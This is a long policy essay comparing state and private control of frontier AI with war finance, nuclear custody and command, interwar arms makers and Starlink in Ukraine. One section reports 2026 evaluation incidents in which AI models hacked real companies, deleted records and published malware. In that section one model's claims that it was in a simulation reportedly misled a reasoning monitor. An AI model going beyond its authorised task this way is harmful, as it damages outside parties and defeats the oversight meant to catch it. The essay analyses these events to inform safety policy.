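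Even governments that depend on taxes can borrow to delay charging taxpayers for a war. Adam Smith thought a sudden tax increase would leave people "disgusted with the war", and a 2019 Phenomenal World interview about war finance describes how leaders borrow so that citizens do not feel the sacrifice. Sarah Kreps has studied how the United States borrowed to pay for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which she calls "hide-and-seek" wars, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

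Private wealth makes it easier for governments to borrow for war. Harrison's *Capitalism at War* reviews the evidence and concludes, with some simplification, that capitalism has lowered the cost of war but has not tended to favor it. A government that can quickly borrow large sums from private owners may be able to go to war before debating the taxes to pay for it.

#### How much money AI would bring a government

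A government would need an enormous income from AI to become independent of its taxpayers. The US government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. If American AI companies made combined profits of $400 billion a year and paid all of it to their owners, a 5 per cent stake would bring the Treasury $20 billion, or 0.4 per cent of its present revenue. Half-ownership, as Senator Sanders proposes, would bring $200 billion, or 4 per cent. Profits would have to reach $2.5 trillion a year for a half share to replace a quarter of present revenue.

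That could change if AI replaced a large part of human labour. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and much of that money comes from wages. If wages shrank and AI profits grew, a government that owned the companies would need its citizens' money much less. It might also need fewer of them as soldiers.

Private ownership would not fully preserve the restraint in that case. The government could tax the companies, but it would then bargain with a handful of executives and large shareholders instead of millions of workers. These taxpayers might oppose a war that threatened their data centres, or support one that brought them contracts. Under McDonald's theory, private owners have power over the government's money, but whether they use it for peace depends on what they stand to lose.

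While companies are still building frontier AI, private ownership may make the government less dependent on taxpayers. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think that private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Investors are paying for a technology that the Pentagon can use for a fraction of what it cost to develop. A state programme like Aschenbrenner's would need trillions of dollars from Congress, and the public's representatives could refuse. State ownership might therefore make the government more dependent on taxpayers while AI was being developed, but less dependent on them once it became very profitable.

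### A crisis without much AI trade

If the United States and China stop selling each other AI, they would have little AI trade to lose in a crisis, though they would still have other trade at stake. Market signals and the need for taxpayers' money would remain because they depend on what happens inside each country.

Once a crisis has begun, market signals are a more useful restraint than taxpayers. Shares can fall within hours of a threat, while taxpayers mostly influence how a country arms beforehand and how long it can keep fighting. A president can order a cyberattack using models and weapons already paid for. If the state took over the AI laboratories, market signals would weaken but not disappear, because other businesses and the market for government debt also produce them.

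Market signals mainly help leaders judge whether a threat is serious. They help much less when a government already believes the threat and fears a sudden shift in power. Falling share prices in New York might persuade Beijing that Washington was determined to keep its lead in AI, and so strengthen China's motive for a preventive attack.

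## What nuclear command and control shows about accidents and unauthorised acts

Trade, markets and taxpayers can restrain leaders who are deciding whether to escalate, but a confrontation can also get worse through an accident or an act that no leader ordered. Governments have spent eighty years trying to prevent accidents and unauthorised acts involving nuclear weapons. The United States tried to do this partly by giving ownership of the weapons, custody of them and authority over their use to different people.

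### Who owned, held and could use the bomb

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American forces planned to use a third atomic bomb on August 19, 1945. When President Truman learned of the plan, he told his commanders not to use another without his explicit approval, according to a report reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025). His instruction settled who could order a nuclear attack, but the US government took another two decades to decide who would hold the weapons.

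The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs) under government control. A new Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, took over the bombs from the army. Contractors still did much of the technical work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and from 1949 an AT&T subsidiary ran the Sandia laboratory, but neither owned the weapons it helped to design.

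The armed forces wanted custody of the bombs back, and the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) sets out their case. They argued that soldiers had to handle and repair a weapon before they could rely on it in battle, and that when two authorities controlled one function, "there is room for failure to act". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to hand them over. Truman had already sent bombers to Europe, but he refused, and the bombs stayed in the United States under civilian custody.

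In practice this civilian custody was weak. By about 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and roughly 500 military personnel. The military personnel inspected and maintained the weapons under civilian supervision. At least one commissioner called civilian custody "an empty concept". In 1950 Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs overseas, and in 1951 he sent the first nuclear components to Guam.

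In 1955, President Eisenhower released some hydrogen bombs to military bases and ships but kept those above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Stationing civilian custodians on ships proved impractical, so from 1956 the commission appointed the ship's captain as its custodian, which made him answerable to the commission for bombs that the navy might order him to use.

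In 1959, Eisenhower gave the military custody of all the weapons at its bases and on its ships, about 82 per cent of the stockpile. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up the rest in 1967, which cut 36 jobs and saved $293,000 a year. By then, crews kept many warheads mounted on missiles, and the time for a decision had shrunk from hours to minutes. A separate civilian custodian made less sense for thousands of weapons on alert than it had for a few dozen bombs in storage.

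Nuclear fuel moved in the opposite direction, from government to private ownership. In August 1964, President Johnson signed a law that let private companies own special nuclear materials, which include the enriched uranium used in power stations. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), Johnson said that compulsory federal ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) states that it does not diminish the government's existing power to regulate these materials. A company could therefore own reactor fuel while the government decided how the company stored and used it.

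### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the central problem of command and control its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks explains, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority gives the order and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often undermine the other. For example, requiring a code from Washington stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon, but it would also stop a loyal officer from firing one after an attack had destroyed Washington.

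Feaver called control "assertive" when political leaders keep the ability to use nuclear weapons to themselves, and "delegative" when they pass it down to commanders. Governments move between the two, and the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* warns that some states may change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

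Eisenhower delegated more authority over nuclear weapons than the public knew. He began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of the United States, and in late 1959 he approved wider instructions giving senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). For instance, if Soviet missiles hit the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command could retaliate. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

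Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the drafts of his instructions so that no commander would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Yet the final text did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority if Soviet-led armies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks.

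Delegation can help crisis stability if an enemy knows that killing the president will not prevent retaliation. But Eisenhower kept the instructions so secret that they only came to light in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders did not know about the arrangement, so it could not deter them, and from the start it carried the risk that a commander might misjudge an attack.

### Coded locks

By 1960, American nuclear bombs were loaded on allied aircraft in Europe that were ready for take-off, with only a small American detachment to prevent misuse. Congressional investigators doubted that this counted as American custody under the law and recommended putting locks on the weapons. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until officials had plans to install the locks, the National Security Archive reports.

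The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. Attached to it was a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible purposes, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stopping a single "psychotic" individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
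- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops under high tension or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop an individual and would deter misuse by troops. He did not think they could stop someone who had captured a weapon, unless engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when tampered with.

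He also explained that any level of command could hold the code. Headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded it, and the custodian would then have as much freedom as before. How assertive the control is therefore depends on the rules about who knows the code, and a frightened government can relax those rules in minutes. Officials expected to finish installing the locks in August 1964, nearly two years after the Cuban missile crisis.

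### October 27, 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis began when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On its most dangerous day, forces on both sides came close to using nuclear weapons without an order from their leaders.

An American U-2 spy plane had left Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, lost his way and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off to bring him home. Because of the crisis alert, ground crews had armed the F-102s with nuclear air-to-air missiles. The pilots were not supposed to fire them without permission, but nothing on the aircraft would have stopped them. Maultsby escaped. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pointed out to Kennedy that Soviet forces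 could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

In the Atlantic, American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, come to the surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew were exhausted by the heat and out of contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, before another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other participants have disputed details of this story. Accounts also differ on what permission Savitsky needed, but he had the weapon, and Moscow could not reach him in time to stop him.

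In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used American incidents of this kind to compare two theories. The first is that organisations can run very dangerous technology almost without failure if they train people well and build in backups. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents" theory, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to recover. Sagan found so many close calls in military records that he concluded the second theory explained the history better, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the first.

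Some of the close calls came from the safety measures themselves. On October 25, 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm set off the signal there for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, after a test tape simulating such an attack had run just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan also found that organisations learned little from such episodes, because the people responsible had reasons to hide them or explain them away.

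Every one of these incidents ended safely because someone intervened or a safeguard worked, but 45 years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was tiny. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 64 per cent chance of getting through those 45 years without one.

States controlled all the forces involved, so state control does not prevent accidents and unauthorised acts. But the record cannot show whether companies would have done better or worse, because no private company ever had custody of the American nuclear arsenal.

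### AI models that got out of their tests

In 2026, several developers found that their models had entered real outside systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies. An outside firm had apparently misconfigured the test, and Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

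Anthropic published a much fuller assessment in September, after finding a fourth case. One outside partner had built all four tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were switched off. One model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded the real company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

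None of Wiesner's four purposes quite covers these cases. Nobody stole the models or used them without permission. Authorised people started an authorised exercise, and the models went beyond it by treating a stranger's computer as part of the assignment. Nuclear planners worried about the people who held the weapon, since a bomb cannot expand its own task.

Eisenhower's concern with wording is a closer parallel. Anthropic's instructions never specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When researchers replayed parts of the case involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, until that evidence became unambiguous. Good instructions would therefore have helped with Opus 4.7 but may have done little for Mythos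 5.

The cases also support Sagan's doubts about backups. When Anthropic later tested several monitoring systems on the records, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main attacks. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true. The second line of defence would have failed for the same reason as the first, since both treated real computers as a simulation. Operators in New Jersey made the opposite mistake in 1962, when they took a simulation for a real attack.

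Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A state can make the same kinds of mistake as a company's contractor, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

The problem also has an "always" side. The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic was partly that the company might disable or alter its model when the military needed it. Anthropic's intrusions were failures of "never", and tighter restrictions on what a model may do should reduce them, but the model may then refuse an urgent, lawful task from an officer defending a network.

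### If the target had been a rival's network

The victims in these accounts were companies and other outside organisations. If a model had accidentally entered a Chinese military network instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers and an American AI model. They would have known of reports that the National Security Agency uses such models against Chinese networks. Beijing would then have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident, spying or preparation for an attack.

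The American government might not have been able to help. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. If Beijing had asked about it in March, American officials could have sincerely denied any knowledge of it. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 test records and missed the relevant ones, and a later search had to cover roughly 481 million. Gemini's intrusions in May became public in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

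Their first explanation might also have been wrong. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account of what they believed. Revising an explanation as evidence comes in is good practice, but a suspicious government might take it as proof of lying during a crisis.

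How alarming the intrusion would be depends on what the rival already believed. Suppose Chinese leaders think that if Washington were preparing to attack, there would be a 50 per cent chance of seeing such an intrusion, and that otherwise the chance would be 5 per cent. In a quiet year they put the probability of an American attack at 2 per cent. After the intrusion, it should rise to

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 17 per cent.

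In a crisis over Taiwan, they would already put the probability at 30 per cent, and the same intrusion would raise it to 81 per cent. The original first-strike example set the threshold for striking at 60 per cent, so they would strike in the crisis but not in the quiet year.

If accidents like these were common and well known, the rival might expect to see one 20 per cent of the time even when no attack was coming. The intrusion would then raise the rival's estimate of the probability of an attack during the crisis to only 52 per cent, and the rival would wait. Public disclosure of accidents therefore helps crisis stability to some extent, because it gives other governments a reason to believe in them, but it also makes it easier for a real attacker to pass off an intrusion as an accident.

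The events of 1962 show that an unauthorised act can kill someone during a crisis without starting a war. On the same day as Maultsby's flight, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to attack the missile site if this happened, but he decided not to retaliate immediately. He knew what the Soviet forces had done and had time to think about it. Someone defending a network might not know whether an intruder had stolen a few files or disabled an early-warning system.

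### One developer or five

More developers mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance a year of causing a serious incident across a border, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77 per cent. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent.

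The 5 per cent risk is an invented figure. A single state programme with the same risk looks much safer than several developers if we assume that the developers fail independently, that their security stays the same, and that the state programme is no riskier than a company.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk for each developer | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 5% |
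| Five independent developers | 5% | 23% |
| Five developers that share some causes of failure | 5% | 13% |
| Five independent developers with better security | 2% | 10% |
| One state programme that takes more risks | 25% | 25% |

In the third row, a flaw in a widely used testing system has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing an incident at all five companies, and each company's other risks bring its total to 5 per cent. Shared causes lower the chance of any incident in a given year because the failures happen together, but they make it much more likely that several companies have incidents in the same year. If the risks were independent, the chance of all five companies causing an incident in the same year would be about one in three million. With the shared flaw, it is at least 3 per cent. A rival that traced five simultaneous intrusions to five American companies would find it hard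 to believe they were a coincidence. The 2026 cases suggest that shared causes matter, since badly configured tests by outside firms led to both Anthropic's intrusions and, apparently, Google's.

Several developers can be as safe as one, but only if each has much better security. Five independent developers would each need to cut their risk to about 1 per cent for their combined risk to match that of a single developer at 5 per cent. If only the careless companies improve, the weakest of the others may still account for most of the danger. A government could require every developer to isolate its tests from the internet without taking over any of them.

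The state programme keeps its advantage unless its yearly risk is above 23 per cent. That seems high, but the programme might run far more offensive operations than a company does, and secrecy would keep outsiders from spotting its mistakes. Five state laboratories, each with a 5 per cent risk, would have the same 23 per cent chance of an incident as five companies.

The rival's response also differs. Suppose each company or state programme has a 5 per cent chance of causing an incident each year. The rival might accept a company's incidents as accidents and retaliate after only 2 per cent of them, but retaliate after 10 per cent of those caused by a state programme. Each company would then have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of provoking retaliation, and five companies together would have a chance of about 0.5 per cent, roughly the same as a single state programme. The state programme would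 have fewer accidents than the five companies, but the rival would be more likely to see each one as an attack.

Intrusions of all kinds were evidently more common in 2026 than 5 per cent per developer would suggest, since at least four leading American developers had one come to light within a few months. It is a matter of judgement how many of these would count as serious cross-border incidents, and one unusual year is a poor basis for estimating a long-term rate. The risk also changes with each new model. In Anthropic's recreation of one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, though the company is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

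### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who decide when to release a powerful model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when people use it maliciously. A president can also refuse to launch a missile, but after a company releases a model, its customers make many of the decisions about how to use it.

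Custody of model weights is much harder to define than custody of bombs because weights can be copied. A company can give the Pentagon a full set and keep its own, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had a bomb after handing it to the air force. Civilian custody worked in the 1940s partly because there were so few bombs. In April 1947, Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13.

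The usual nuclear safeguards also depend on the weapons almost never being used, which makes it practical for a president to approve each launch. A popular AI model may carry out 100 million tasks in a day. Even if each task had a one in ten billion chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one such incident in a year would be about 97 per cent. No official could approve every task, so safety has to come mostly from how the model behaves and from limits on what it can access. Coded locks might still suit a small number of especially dangerous uses, such as an attack on another country's power grid.

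AI is also a commercial product, which makes the rules for nuclear fuel more relevant than the rules for bombs. The US government let companies own the fuel in 1964 because they needed it to run power stations, and officials could still count and inspect it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that large language models, like nuclear explosions, depend on finite physical inputs that governments can control. For AI, these include advanced chips and the electricity to run them. But a trained model, unlike nuclear fuel, can be copied and published online, so inspectors who count chips may learn who is able to train a powerful model without learning who already has one.

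## What private arms makers and wartime contractors have done

Private companies have designed, made and sold most modern non-nuclear weapons. After the First World War, many people blamed these companies for the war, and several governments considered taking over the industry. That debate is the closest precedent for the argument over whether companies or states should control frontier AI.

In 1919 the members of the League of Nations agreed in Article 8 of its Covenant that private arms manufacture was "open to grave objections". By 1921, as Grant recounts in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, a League commission had listed the charges against arms companies, which were accused of causing wars, using political influence to win orders, forming rings to exploit their own governments and bribing foreign officials. Public anger faded in the mid-1920s but returned after Germany left the Geneva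 disarmament conference in 1933. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial British poll of 1934–35, about 90 per cent of participants wanted an international ban on making and selling arms for private profit.

### The American inquiry

In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate the arms industry. Shorten argues in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee concentrated on wars in South America and the rearming of Germany. People mostly remember it, however, for asking whether arms makers had drawn the United States into the First World War.

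The best evidence in the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) concerns salesmen who used one country's purchases to frighten another into buying. The British company Vickers sold Chile a large battle fleet soon after the First World War, which alarmed Peru, Argentina and Brazil. An American company, Electric Boat, then sold submarines to Peru, though its president had recognised that they would not bring Peru victory and might make a conflict more likely. When Chile and Peru settled their quarrel, a company vice president complained to Vickers about the "pernicious activities" of the State Department. In China, Boeing's agent expected that selling ten aircraft to the government in Canton would bring orders from the rival government in Nanking.

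The committee found that nearly all the American companies it investigated had at times used what amounted to bribery abroad. It found no record of any of them supporting a proposal to limit arms. American shipbuilders with $53.7 million of cruiser orders employed an agent at the 1927 Geneva naval conference, and he later claimed credit for the conference's failure. He probably exaggerated, because Britain and the United States genuinely disagreed about how many cruisers each needed and how large they should be.

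The committee did not find that arms makers alone had started any war, a more careful position than many of its supporters took. But it thought it dangerous to leave the companies free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". Most of its evidence came from South America and China. It acknowledged that the companies' activities in Europe mattered more to peace, and left those for European governments to investigate.

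Some of the pressure to sell came from the American government. The War Department encouraged companies to export modern weapons so that they would still be in business when the next war came, and it considered this more important than keeping the designs secret. A state that relies on private arms makers but buys little from them in peacetime has a reason to help them arm other countries.

The committee also worried about how little power the government would have over these companies in a war. The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) describes a lawsuit over ships that Bethlehem had built during the First World War at an average profit of 22 per cent of their cost. A court-appointed official found no fraud. He reasoned that the government had to accept Bethlehem's terms because it needed the company's organisation as well as its shipyards, and could not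 make an unwilling organisation perform. A government that seized an AI laboratory would face a similar difficulty, because it could take the computers and the model weights but the researchers could resign.

Four of the seven senators recommended that the government own enough plants to build every warship and supply much of the army's needs, while the other three preferred strict regulation, according to the Press Association's *Munition Makers*. Congress did not nationalize the industry, but between 1935 and 1937 it passed neutrality acts that banned arms exports to countries at war and, from 1936, loans to them. In January 1939 President Roosevelt warned that such laws might help an aggressor and deny aid to its victim. The inquiry thus changed who could buy American weapons far more than who made them, and it is doubtful that this made war less likely.

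#### Ownership and control in Europe

Campaigners often assumed that whoever owned an arms company controlled it. The French company Schneider bought most of the Czechoslovak arms maker Škoda in 1919, and many writers treated Škoda as controlled by Schneider and Schneider as controlled by the French government. Some even accused Schneider of helping to finance Hitler through Škoda. Grant writes that these allegations have not been borne out, and that a company's owners are not always the people who control it. A rival government trying to work out who controls an AI company could make the same mistake, and in a crisis it would have little time to correct it.

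### Britain and the need for spare capacity

Britain's Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms sat in 1935 and 1936. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) summarises the evidence from a campaigner's point of view. David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, who had both run the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, wanted the state to take over the industry. Addison said that private companies had failed to make enough munitions until the ministry took charge in 1915. The chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries told the commissioners, "I have no objection to selling to both sides." His company had sold chemicals to both Japan and China during their conflict.

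Sir Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, said that abolishing private arms manufacture would be a disaster for imperial defence, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Arms Commission* (1936). But when a commissioner suggested that private manufacture did not exist in wartime, Hankey replied that there would probably be government control in all countries. On this view, the choice between private and state control mostly concerns peacetime and the first days of a crisis.

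The commission unanimously rejected nationalization. It wanted limits on profits, stricter export licences and a minister with power over supply and costs. An arms industry has to expand enormously in an emergency, and The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains how British companies met this need. Foreign orders kept specialised plants and workers busy in peacetime, and civilian factories could switch to military production.

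The government accepted the case against a state monopoly but refused to create a Ministry of Supply, and adopted only some of the export controls. Hankey had opposed the commission's main proposals as a witness, and then helped draft the government's response. The government did not agree to a Ministry of Supply until 1939, which was too late to help much with rearmament, according to Arming All Sides.

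*The British military-industrial complex in history* (Edgerton, 2008) gives reasons to doubt both sides. It points out that state factories made most of Britain's small arms for much of the twentieth century, along with many of its explosives and heavy guns. Supporters of nationalization paid these factories little attention, although they could have used them to examine whether state arms makers behaved any better than private ones. The commission's faith in civilian factories also looks doubtful in hindsight, because Edgerton finds that relatively little civilian industry switched to making arms in the Second World War. Most of the extra production came from new specialised plants and from existing arms companies that expanded.

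The companies also tried to shape public opinion. In the 1920s the aircraft maker Frederick Handley Page offered the Air League, which campaigned for a stronger air force, £5,000 a year for two years if it appointed a particular critic of government policy as its secretary general. He withdrew the offer after it appeared in The Times. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* concludes that manufacturers had extensive links with the league but did not simply dictate its policy. The league was often short of money and sometimes turned down subscriptions from arms makers.

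### France nationalizes

France went further than Britain or the United States. The left-wing Popular Front government took office in June 1936, and in July the Chamber of Deputies voted 484 to 85 for a bill to nationalize arms production. Private companies that stayed in the business would need revocable government licences and permission to accept foreign orders, according to the Auckland Star's *State Control* (1936). Defence minister Édouard Daladier told the Senate that other countries that wanted peace could show it by following France's example.

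The French government soon had to deal with companies that made both military and civilian goods. The Spectator's *France and the War Industries* (1936) gave Renault as an example, since most of its business had nothing to do with weapons. France solved this by taking over Renault's tank workshop and leaving the car business private. It also took over several of Schneider's arms works and merged much of the aircraft industry into six state-controlled companies, though the main makers of aircraft engines stayed private. An AI company would be harder to divide, because the same model may write advertisements for one customer and search for software flaws for another.

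Historians disagree about how nationalization affected French readiness. Factories delivered only about 40 to 50 military aircraft a month in 1938, and critics blamed nationalization, strikes and the new forty-hour week. But the industry had entered the decade with many small workshops poorly suited to mass production, and the air force had ordered too few aircraft and kept changing the designs. After the government spent heavily on machinery and placed larger orders, output rose to several hundred a month by the spring of 1940. Nationalization may have delayed production at first and made the later expansion easier. The way French commanders used their forces contributed more to the defeat of 1940 than factory ownership did.

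The effect on peace is easier to judge, because no rival followed France's example. Most German arms makers stayed in private hands and rearmed the country under Hitler's direction. The Soviet state owned its whole arms industry, and in 1939 it joined Germany in invading Poland and then attacked Finland. These countries differed in far more than ownership, but their record gives little support to the idea that private profit from arms production is the main cause of war.

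### The next contract

Weapons designers need a new project when the current one ends, whether they work for a company or a ministry. In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth found that large production lines in the American aerospace industry usually received a contract for a similar product soon after finishing the last one. Lockheed's missile division went from the Polaris submarine missile to its successor, Poseidon, and Lockheed's Georgia factory went from the C-141 transport aircraft to the larger C-5.

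Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative". The Pentagon wanted to keep an experienced team that would take years to rebuild, and members of Congress wanted to protect jobs in their districts. Contractors could benefit from this arrangement without inventing a foreign threat, though a frightening threat made the next contract easier to defend.

Soviet weapons came from state design bureaus with no shareholders, but chief designers still competed for money, staff and access to factories. The missile designer Vladimir Chelomei employed Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son. In the late 1960s, Chelomei's bureau and a rival bureau under Mikhail Yangel fought so bitterly over the next generation of long-range missiles that people in the industry called the dispute a "little civil war". Each bureau had powerful allies in the government and the armed forces. Leonid Brezhnev eventually let both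 go ahead, and the Soviet Union deployed two missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, that did much the same job.

Something similar had already happened in the United States, where a government laboratory promoting its own weapon helped create one of the irritants in the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1950s the army's own engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama designed the Jupiter missile, while the air force worked with the Douglas company on Thor, which had nearly the same range. Neither service would give up its missile, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower approved both. The United States then placed Jupiters in Turkey, and in 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the deal that settled the crisis.

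Ownership may have had more effect on who proposed new weapons. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista argued that American weapons often began with scientists, companies and officers who promoted an idea until leaders adopted it. In the more centralised and secretive Soviet system, a major new weapon usually needed a decision from the top, often in response to something the Americans had done. If AI follows the same pattern, competing laboratories would produce more surprises, while a single state programme would produce fewer but could put more resources behind each one. But Evangelista's comparison is as much about centralisation as ownership, so five state laboratories might behave more like the American system.

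A private arms industry can also be harder to shrink than a public one. After the Cold War, the US government closed four of its eight naval shipyards, but all six of the large private yards that built its warships survived the 1990s. Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky, who studied the defence industry, argued that private contractors were better than public facilities at defending themselves politically. By then, though, the government yards mainly repaired ships, so the navy could close some of them without losing its ability to build new ones.

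An AI company with many civilian customers can survive the end of a military contract, so it should be under less pressure to win another. A state laboratory would have no civilian income, so its director would have to persuade officials to pay for the next training run. News of a Chinese breakthrough would be one of the director's most persuasive arguments.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Arms makers usually lose control of a weapon when they deliver it. Elon Musk's company SpaceX keeps control of Starlink, its satellite internet service, because it operates the satellites and decides where customers can connect. SpaceX switched on the service in Ukraine in February 2022, two days after the Russian invasion began, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it for communications, drones and artillery.

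In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats that used Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) at first reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this account. Coverage there had never been on, the Ukrainians had not realised this, and Musk refused an emergency request to turn it on. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

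Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". According to Isaacson, the Russian ambassador in Washington had told Musk that an attack on Crimea could bring a nuclear response. Musk later said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have activated it if the president had ordered him to.

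In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. It cited three people familiar with the order. Ukrainian troops suddenly lost communications, drones stopped sending pictures, and artillery crews struggled to find their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian forces failed as a result. One of Reuters' sources said Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify what was wrong.

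The two decisions carried different risks. At Sevastopol, Musk declined to provide new service, and the attack failed before it reached the fleet. If the Kherson report is right, he cut off without warning a service that soldiers were already relying on in battle.

#### Whether the refusal prevented escalation

President Biden and other American officials had similar fears to Musk's. On October 6, 2022, Biden said the world faced its greatest risk of nuclear "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis, and officials were seriously considering how to respond if Russia used a nuclear weapon. A refusal that delayed a large attack during those weeks could have lowered the danger.

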